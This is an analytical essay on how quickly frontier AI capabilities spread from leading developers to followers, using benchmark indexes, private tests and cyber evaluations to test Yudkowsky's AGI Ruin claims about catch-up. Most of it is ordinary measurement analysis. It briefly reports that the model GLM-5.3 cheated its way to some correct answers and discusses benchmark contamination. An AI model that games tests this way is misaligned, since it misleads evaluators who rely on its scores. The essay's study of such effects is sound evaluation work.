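# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread from leaders to followers, and through which channels

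## What would have to spread for AGI to become buildable by many

AI capabilities spread when an ability that first appears in one developer's model later appears in the models of others. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. The *leader* is the developer that first reaches a capability, a *follower* is any developer that reaches it later, and the *lag* is the time between the two. Lags can be short. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model in October 2026 matched the best private models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by a research group that tracks trends in AI.

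The lag between leaders and followers matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can do. A ten-year lag would give the first builder, or its government, ten years to decide what to do with AGI before others have it too, while a lag of one or two years would mean that everyone who had caught up soon shared in that decision.

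In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why AGI would probably kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that others would quickly catch up with the leading developer. The fourth reason is that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is ...". (GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models.) Two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, he writes, "5 other actors will have the capability". He expects the capability to keep spreading after that, to "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power". He argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, left the passage unchanged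 in its later edition of the list.

Yudkowsky treats the ability to build AGI and the ability to destroy the world as the same thing. Whether AGI would be that dangerous is a separate dispute. Three parts of his account of how the ability to build AGI would spread can be tested without settling that dispute.

Yudkowsky's figure of two years for others to catch up is loose. Elsewhere in the same post, Facebook AI Research catches up after six months and an open-source group after a year, and another passage gives the margin as "six months or three years". In an earlier conversation, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, somebody else builds AGI "3 months or 2 years later". A fair reading is a range from three months to three years, so a finding of ten years would count against him, but eighteen months would not.

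Five other actors could simply be the next five richest AI companies, and they and the leader could conceivably sign a treaty. The "increasingly weak actors" are a much larger and poorer group, and the fact that several large companies keep pace with each other is little evidence of whether that group could build AGI.

Yudkowsky names plentiful chips and improving, published algorithms as the ways AGI could become buildable by many. He does not mention engineers changing employers, models learning from other models, or leaked models, any of which could spread a capability even if publication stopped.

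### Using a model, holding a copy, building an equal

People who say that a capability "has spread" may mean any of three things, and much of the confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

People other than a model's developer may be able to *use* the model, *hold* a copy of it, or *build* an equal one. Users send requests to the model on the developer's machines and get answers back. Holding a copy mostly means having the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking anybody. Developers of *closed* models offer use only, while anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model.

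When Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went on sale on 23 October 2026, anyone with a payment card could use it, but nobody could yet download it. It cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

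About two weeks later, by 5 November, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on a public site, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and activates about 104 billion at a time. Interconnected reported that the files for Kimi K3, from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run the model. Such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so 64 of them cost more than a million dollars, though they can also be rented. Only organisations with a substantial budget can therefore run a model that anyone can download.

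Nobody can rebuild Kimi K3 from what Moonshot released. Moonshot published the model's weights, its code and much of its training software, but according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, it withheld the training datasets and described only how it had collected them.

Yudkowsky's argument needs actors who can go ahead without the leader's permission. Being able to use a model isn't enough, because the developer can refuse a request, watch what users do, or close the account. When Moonshot compared K3 with its rivals, a tenth of the tasks on one of its own coding benchmarks set off the safeguard against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who holds the model's weights faces no such check. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 does require a separate agreement from companies that resell the model and take in more than $20 million over twelve months, but a licence is unlikely to deter a group that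 means harm. The developer can therefore act only before release, and Moonshot did cut hacking data beforehand, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Holding a model and building one both satisfy the claim, but holding can spread much faster. The number of holders can go from one to thousands in an afternoon, while builders emerge one at a time, each after a long and expensive effort. Builders can also go on to make the next, stronger model, which holders may be unable to do.

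K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that this training raised the model's score on an in-house test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. Other holders of the K3 weights were free to try the same with their own data and chips, without paying for K3's original training.

Readers can check a claim about spreading by asking whether its evidence concerns who can build a model, who holds a copy or who can use it. Ten thousand downloads of one model are evidence of one builder and up to ten thousand holders. The distinction also affects dates. K3.1 Pro was available to users about twelve days before it could be downloaded, so an analyst measuring a three-month lag would be off by more than a tenth if they used the wrong date.

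### What building a model takes

Developers train a large model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and, often, images. In *post-training*, developers train it further on worked examples and on tasks where it is rewarded for success. Both stages require chips, methods, data and skilled people.

Chips are the easiest of these to put a number on. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. To turn such a figure into money, Epoch AI uses this formula:

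cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in training. Epoch AI gives the chip's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If we assume, for illustration, that utilisation is 35% and a chip rents for $2 an hour, Grok 4's compute comes to about 400 million chip-hours, or $800 million. To finish in ninety days, a developer would need some 186,000 chips running continuously. These results depend on the two assumptions, and halving the utilisation would double the bill.

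That covers only the training run. Before it, developers spend heavily on experiments to find out which training recipes work, as Josh You of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A follower who copies a proven recipe can skip many of these experiments, which is one reason to expect the second builder to pay less than the first. Still, few organisations could match what the top developers now spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

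Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth helps followers trying to match an existing capability, because their target is fixed. Suppose the first AGI took a tenth of the computing power sold in one quarter. Two years later, at the same growth rate, an identical run would take 1.6% of a quarter's sales, even without better methods. This is the "smaller and smaller fraction" Yudkowsky describes, and the arithmetic holds as long as sales keep growing at that rate. But if a handful of companies buy most of the chips, even 1.6% of the world's supply can be out of reach for everybody else.

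Extra chips help less without good methods. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had seen, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and Transformer reports a suspicion that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Moonshot had less compute and worked on its methods instead. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," said its president, Yutong Zhang, as quoted in Fortune (2026). By the company's measurements, K3 needs about 2.5 times fewer FLOP than its predecessor K2 to predict unseen data equally well. A follower that adopted such a method would gain as much as it would from 2.5 times the chips, and Moonshot has described its own in a public technical report.

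Training data includes more than text from the internet. According to Neurohive, specialised models from earlier Kimi generations wrote the worked examples for K3's post-training, and people checked and labelled them. Software agents searched the web for material for new tasks. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, sealed-off computers where the model can attempt a task without doing damage. A newcomer has no earlier models of its own to write examples, though it could use another developer's.

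Skilled people are the hardest ingredient to count. Someone has to know which of the many published methods work, and how to keep a model of this size training across thousands of chips. The infrastructure part of K3's technical report is longer than the parts on architecture and post-training combined, which suggests that much of the labour went into infrastructure. AI is starting to do some of this work. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up the low-level programs that run on the chips. If that continues, a shortage of experts will protect the leaders less than it has so far.

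Finally, someone has to judge whether the new model matches the old one. This is usually done with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical programming tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But two models can tie on one set of tasks and be far apart on another. The base model, K3, also came close to the leaders on popular benchmarks. In a joint test by the British and American government AI institutes, however, it failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 target systems, well behind the best closed models.

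### The channels, and the order of the estimate

A capability can reach followers through five channels:

- **Cheaper training.** Better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of a level already reached until a follower can afford it.
- **Publication.** Papers, technical reports and released code tell followers which methods work.
- **Staff movement.** Researchers who change employers take with them what nobody wrote down.
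- **Distillation.** A follower trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- **Released or stolen weights.** The follower gets the finished model itself.

Only the last of these creates holders directly, while the other four help people build. Distillation can begin with ordinary use, because a customer who can question a closed model can also collect its answers and train another model on them. Use alone does not satisfy Yudkowsky's claim, but it can help a user become a builder. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, Fortune reports. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) raises the possibility that K3 was itself partly trained by distillation, since its skills in hacking and mathematics trail its benchmark scores, but this is only a suspicion.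 Developers can also distil their own models, as Moonshot did when it trained nine specialised versions of K3 and combined them into one.

Estimating how long AGI would take to spread involves five steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

1. Measure the lag on benchmarks. What one can observe is the *backward-looking lag*: how long ago the leaders stood where the best follower stands today.
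2. Check that figure against tests that followers could not have trained for, and against models that the leaders have built and not released. Either can make the true lag longer than the measured one.
3. Estimate *catch-up progress*, the yearly factor by which the training compute needed for an already reached capability falls. Cheaper training also lets the leaders go further for the same money, so a falling cost does not by itself mean a shrinking lag.
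4. Weigh each channel. Ask how much of the lag it explains, and whether it would still be open for AGI. A leader might stop publishing, limit what customers can do, or guard its weights far more closely.
5. Project forward. The *forward-looking lag* is how long followers will take to reach where the leaders stand today. Work it out separately for the next few large companies and for actors with a small fraction of their computing power, and set the results beside Yudkowsky's two years and five actors.

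## Measuring the lag with benchmark indexes

To find out how far a follower trails, an analyst looks up when the leaders' own models were as good as the follower's best model is now. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an *index*, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks.
2. Take the score of the best follower's model.
3. Go through the leaders' models in order of release and stop at the first one that scores as high or higher.
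4. Subtract that model's release date from the follower's.

A single benchmark can't measure the lag for long. Developers work on a popular test until their best models get nearly everything right, and then the test no longer distinguishes them. Most 2023 models would score near zero on today's hard tests, so those tests can't distinguish older models from one another. An index links benchmarks of different ages and difficulties to put models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale.

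### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's score for a model's general capability, based on 41 benchmarks. Its statistical method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who took different tests. When some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare a model that took only the old benchmark with one that took only the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method in full.

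Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. They fit together like this:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing two models near 145, but it does little to distinguish models that are both far above or both far below that level.

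Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates, developers or training compute. It then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The distance between two scores depends partly on these modelling choices. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A lag in months largely avoids this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher and when each came out, so stretching part of the scale would leave it unchanged.

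Each ECI score comes with a 90% interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if Epoch AI's statistical model is right. The interval accounts for noisy and missing test results, but not for the possibility that the benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability or that a developer trained specifically for them.

Epoch AI has also changed how it computes these intervals. In the current version, the two models that fix the scale have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. For the table published in May 2026, Epoch AI instead used bootstrapping, drawing random samples from its benchmark results and refitting the whole index on each one. In that table even GPT-5 has an interval, from 146.4 to 157.6.

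### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it has an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch AI's May table. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. GPT-5 (August, 150.0), GPT-5 Pro (October, 150.2) and GPT-5.1 (13 November, 149.7) had fallen slightly short. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

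The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the match becomes GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the lag grows to 256 days. At the high end, no closed model was ahead on 20 April, so the lag is zero.

That range is too wide, however. The upper end of each model's interval is above its score by 7.6 points for GPT-5, 7.7 for Kimi K2.6 and 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Such similar figures suggest that much of the uncertainty is common to all three models, so if one score should be higher, the others probably should be too. It is therefore a mistake to compare the top of Kimi K2.6's interval with the middle of Gemini 3 Pro's.

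Epoch AI avoids this by comparing two models within each bootstrap sample. It counts a follower as having caught up if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient because the follower counts as caught up whenever the data can't rule out a tie. If Epoch AI required the follower to have the higher score, its estimate of the average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

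The measured lag depends on the date of measurement as much as on the scores. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind the leaders when it came out. On 28 May it was still the best open-weight model with an ECI, and the leaders had passed its level 191 days earlier. A lag measured as of today grows by one day every day until a follower releases a better model.

The leaders' dates can be ambiguous too. Epoch AI's table has two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2025, is matched with o3. It trailed o3 by 346 days counting from the announcement and 229 days counting from the release.

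### Signs that a match has gone wrong

A small difference in score can change which model a follower is matched to, and therefore the measured lag. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22 in January 2026 and is matched to GPT-5, from 173 days earlier. If it had scored 0.1 lower, it would have been matched to o3-pro, and the lag would have been 231 days.

A long standstill among the leaders can also make the measured lag misleading. From March 2023 until February 2024, no closed model with an ECI beat the first version of GPT-4, which scored 126.0. The Chinese model Qwen2-72B scored 125.7 in June 2024, which put it 451 days behind. Less than seven weeks later, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored three points higher, which put it 33 days behind. The measured lag shrank so quickly because followers had crossed the level at which the leaders had been stuck, not because they had made up more than a year of work in seven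 weeks.

The best follower may also be missing from the index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, appears in the May table without an ECI score. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because two strong new open-weight models had too few test results.

Finally, scores change when Epoch AI refits the index. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 tables, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6, and its lag at release fell from 303 days to 207. Anyone who publishes a lag should therefore keep a copy of the table and give its date.

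### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

All these figures are backward-looking lags, while the question about AGI concerns the forward-looking lag, the time followers still need to catch up. Nobody can measure that yet, because the model that will match today's leader doesn't exist. But it can be worked out for past dates and set beside the backward-looking lag that an analyst would have found on the same day. The scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table give these results for three dates on which a new closed model took the lead:

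| Date | New leading model (ECI) | Backward-looking lag of open-weight models that day | Forward-looking lag: time until an open-weight model scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 15.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (142.8) | 3.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 3.7 months | 8.4 months |

In June 2024 the backward-looking lag was almost three times as long as the lag that followed, because of the standstill after GPT-4. On the other two dates it was less than half as long. The dates are hard cases, since the leaders had just moved ahead, but they reveal a weakness in the measure. The backward-looking lag doesn't change on the day a leader releases a much better model, because the follower's score and the older model that matches it are still the same.

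An analyst needs to know how fast each side is improving to convert one lag into the other. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides both speeds, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The best closed models completed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models did, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they were at the open-weight level 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months earlier. It doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models, so at that speed they would reach the closed models' present level in 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months.

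The second figure holds only if the faster growth continues, and forecasts of this kind have failed. Dborin's *Prediction* charted the backward-looking lag of open-weight models and forecast that one matching the frontier would be released on 3 December 2026. That day, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

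### Why the published estimates differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May.

The lag may have grown slightly, but the method also changed. For the earlier figure, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each ECI level. For the later one, it measured how far behind the best open-weight model was on each day, which includes time spent waiting for the next release. The half-month difference between the two figures is too small to show a trend.

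Lambert, an open-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the lag shows no trend. In February 2026, Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* put it at a steady six months or so and expected it to stay between six and nine. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history. These are an expert's judgements and allow for weaknesses that benchmarks miss, which helps to explain why they exceed Epoch AI's averages. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer lag on tests with private questions (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

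Estimates also differ in which models they count as followers. On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, open-weight models were 33 days behind on the ECI. The best Chinese model with an ECI score at the time, Qwen2-72B, was 16 months behind the American leaders. Since then Chinese companies have made most of the best open-weight models, so the two lags are now closer. From May 2024 to April 2026, twelve models in the May table set a new Chinese record. On average they came out 200 days after the first American model at their level. The lags ranged from 34 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 451 for Qwen2-72B.

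The lag of open-weight models also varies with the developer's country. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each figure covers one model on one day and uses Artificial Analysis scores, so they aren't a continuation of Epoch AI's averages.

Comparisons of open and closed models leave out followers that don't release their weights. In the May table, Meta's closed model Muse Spark has an ECI of 155.1. It came out on 8 April 2026, 62 days after the first models to reach that level. Grok 4.20, from xAI, came out 12 days after the first model at its level. Yudkowsky's five other actors could well be companies like these, which lag by weeks. The lag of open-weight models is a better guide to when a capability reaches everybody else.

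The measured lag for the same model can depend on the index. By the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was 105 days (about 3.5 months) behind at its release in December 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applied the same matching rule to the Artificial Analysis index and found a lag of 9.8 months. That index uses the hard benchmarks of 2026, on which old models score so low that their order is partly noise. It is probably more reliable for recent models. It puts GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind.

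Any index also averages skills that spread at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag in cybersecurity is similar, at six to seven months, and both are longer than the four months for general capability. Lambert argues against averaging because a model can be close to the leaders overall but far behind on one test. For concerns about a particular capability, the lag on that capability is the more useful measure.

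### Whether the gap moves in cycles

An average lag would also mislead if the gap regularly opened and closed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In their account, a leading company finds a new method, uses it to train an impressive model and jumps ahead. Other companies then work out what it did and close the gap, until somebody finds the next method.

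They divide the history of language models into three eras. In the first, early scaling, developers mainly made models larger. The second era, of reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The third, of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

For each era, they chose benchmarks current at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. Matching o1 took 8.5 months, and matching Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

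The scores in Epoch AI's table fit the pattern of a gap that opens and closes well, at least for reasoning models. When Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, the best open-weight model was one ECI point behind the best closed one. By 17 December, with o1 on sale, the gap was almost 12 points. DeepSeek-R1, which followed o1 with its own reasoning method, cut it to three points in January 2025. The gap then widened to nearly eight points in November 2025 and more than nine in March 2026. By 1 September 2026 it was down to five, according to Mozilla. The Artificial Analysis series doesn't show the second widening. In that series, the lag fell after December 2024 and has since stayed between about 2 and 3.5 months.

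The claim that catch-up time halves is weaker. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days, about half the time that Cloutier and colleagues found. No open-weight model passed the finished version of o1 until July 2025, 220 days after its release. Kimi K2.6 then passed Opus 4.5 after 147 days, the same 4.8 months as in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. So between the two eras, the catch-up time fell by a third if measured from the finished o1, but rose slightly if measured from o1-preview.

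The result also depends on which model marks the start of the third era. Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and its ECI was 3.6 points higher. No open-weight model in the table had matched that score by late May.

Followers can take less time to catch up without closing in on the leaders, because the leaders may also be releasing models faster. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Followers took fewer months to match Opus 4.5 than to match o1, but the leaders went through about three release intervals in that time, up from about two.

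If AGI comes from a new method, its first builder will be at the start of a cycle, when the gap is widest. The averages of three and four months would then be too low an estimate of its lead. Catch-up times after a jump are a better guide, and in the last two eras they ranged from about four to eight and a half months.

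## Checking the lag against private tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI's average lag of four months depends on benchmark scores and release dates, and both can mislead. A follower's score may overstate its real ability, or understate it because the testers ran the model badly. A leader may also have had a capability for weeks or months before releasing a model that has it.

### How a follower can score above its ability

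A benchmark becomes *contaminated* when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks are posted, and may not filter out the test questions. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

The ECI formula gives a rough idea of how much lag memorisation could hide. Suppose a model would score 50% on a benchmark without memorisation, but has memorised one question in ten. It gets those right and half of the others, so it scores 55%. That adds 2.5 ECI points on a benchmark with the slope of WeirdML (0.08), and about one point on a benchmark with the steeper slope of ARC-AGI (0.21). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) equates the four months with 8 ECI points, so a point is worth about half a month.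 If the model had memorised a tenth of every benchmark in the index, its measured lag would be two to five weeks too short. To hide four months, it would need to have memorised between three and seven questions in ten. Leakage on that scale across a whole index is hard to believe, so leakage is unlikely to be the only cause of a large error.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. They write or buy practice tasks of the same type and keep the training changes that raise the score. They may do this unintentionally, because benchmark makers and developers both prefer tasks whose answers a program can check. The resulting skill is real, but it may not extend to work that no benchmark covers.

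The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has a way to look for such effects. It wrote its own software benchmark, PortBench, and kept it private. The model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

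| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public, science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private, rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so their near-tie there is not very informative. The two software benchmarks allow a better comparison. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public benchmark and five times on the private one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio rose from 2.8 to 5.6, while for Opus 4.8 it was 2.2 on both. Two of the three comparisons therefore suggest that the public benchmark overstated GLM-5.2's ability, although GLM-5.2 may simply find it harder to rewrite a whole program than to repair one.

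Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark. Opus 4.7 came out 61 days before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 131 days before. Z.ai's description therefore implied a lag of at most two months, while CAISI's result implied more than four.

Irregular, an AI security firm, found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had cheated to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating and contamination shorten the measured lag only if they affect followers more than leaders. Contamination affects leaders too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses it in SWE-Bench and two tests that involve images. An inflated score for a leader makes the lag look longer than it is.

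### How testing can put a follower at a disadvantage

Testers usually reach a closed model through its developer, which has a strong incentive to run it well, but they have to choose who runs an open-weight model. Those with private benchmarks often don't want to send their questions to Chinese developers' servers, so they use another hosting company that promises not to keep the data. That company may have bugs that weaken the model slightly and are hard to detect. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 that ran on the hosting service Fireworks. Bad hosting would affect private benchmarks most, so it could make the lag on them look longer than it is.

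CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and running them on its own servers. It used a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai offers its customers. To check that its setup worked correctly, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two public benchmarks.

A model can also score below its ability if testers do too little *elicitation*, the work of getting its best performance. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the answer format that Z.ai recommends, its scores were 5–10% lower.

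The third disadvantage is statistical. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, and the first model to reach a given score often does so by luck. Suppose that ten closed and three open-weight models all have a true score of 48%, and that chance typically moves a result by two points. The best of the ten closed models will score about 51% on average, while the best of the three open ones will score just under 50%. An analyst watching for the first model to score 50% would conclude that the closed models were ahead, although all thirteen are equally good.

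Testers sometimes deliberately give the closed models a further advantage. CAISI, for example, switched off their system-level safeguards in its capability tests to measure the most they could do. That is the right choice for comparing what developers have built, but it overstates the lag in what the public can do, because the versions on sale may refuse the same tasks.

### Public and private benchmarks compared

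The team that runs WeirdML found a longer lag on private questions. Its 2026 study covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least nominally private.

For each benchmark, the team set a series of score levels, usually 5% apart. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was the first open-weight model to reach several levels that o1-preview had reached first, 4.3 months earlier. The team dated each lag by the open-weight model's release. It left out levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, and if the same two models set the lag at several levels of one benchmark, it counted them once.

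Few benchmarks have results for every model, so the first model on record may not be the actual first. The team used a data point only if both models could plausibly have been first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the team overruled it in several cases, each time accepting a point it had rejected. About 110 points remained.

The estimated lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. The lag was longer for reasoning than for other skills, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, which may explain the difference. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference after July 2024.

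These figures are higher than Epoch AI's partly because of the method. A strong new open-weight model may reach several levels at once, including some that closed models passed long before. In a discussion of the study, a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The highest levels it reached would give a lag of about five months, and the lower ones eight or nine. The team agreed with this reading. Epoch AI's method would match the model only with the first closed model to score as high, so it would give the shorter figure. This explains part of the difference between the two studies, but not the difference between public and private benchmarks, which the team treated in the same way.

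The claim that the lag has grown since January 2025 is weaker than it sounds because the lag was unusually small then. DeepSeek-R1 had just closed most of the gap to o1, so almost any later figure will look like growth.

The team found in its own audit that only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way. Three of those six, WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's task lengths, are private. Scores on four of the public benchmarks came largely from developers' own reports or from submissions with varying set-ups. One of these four was Terminal-Bench, where Moonshot later nearly tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

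Several of the private benchmarks aren't fully private either. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the makers of ARC-AGI have to send their questions to the developers of closed models to test those models. Both leaks help closed models, so they would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. The team still suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

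CAISI's results support the direction of the finding. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the American leaders overall, when Epoch AI's average lag was four months. The size of the effect is less certain. Eight to ten months is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, because of the leaks to closed developers and the risk of bad hosting.

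### Hacking skills as a test case

Government testers have published more detailed lag estimates for cybersecurity than for any other skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the best open-weight models of mid-2026 with earlier closed ones.

The institute used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

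The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on the ones before, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

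UK AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. The institute made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities, so the true lags may be slightly shorter. Even so, the longer lag on the longer task fits the view that followers are better at what short tests measure than at sustained work.

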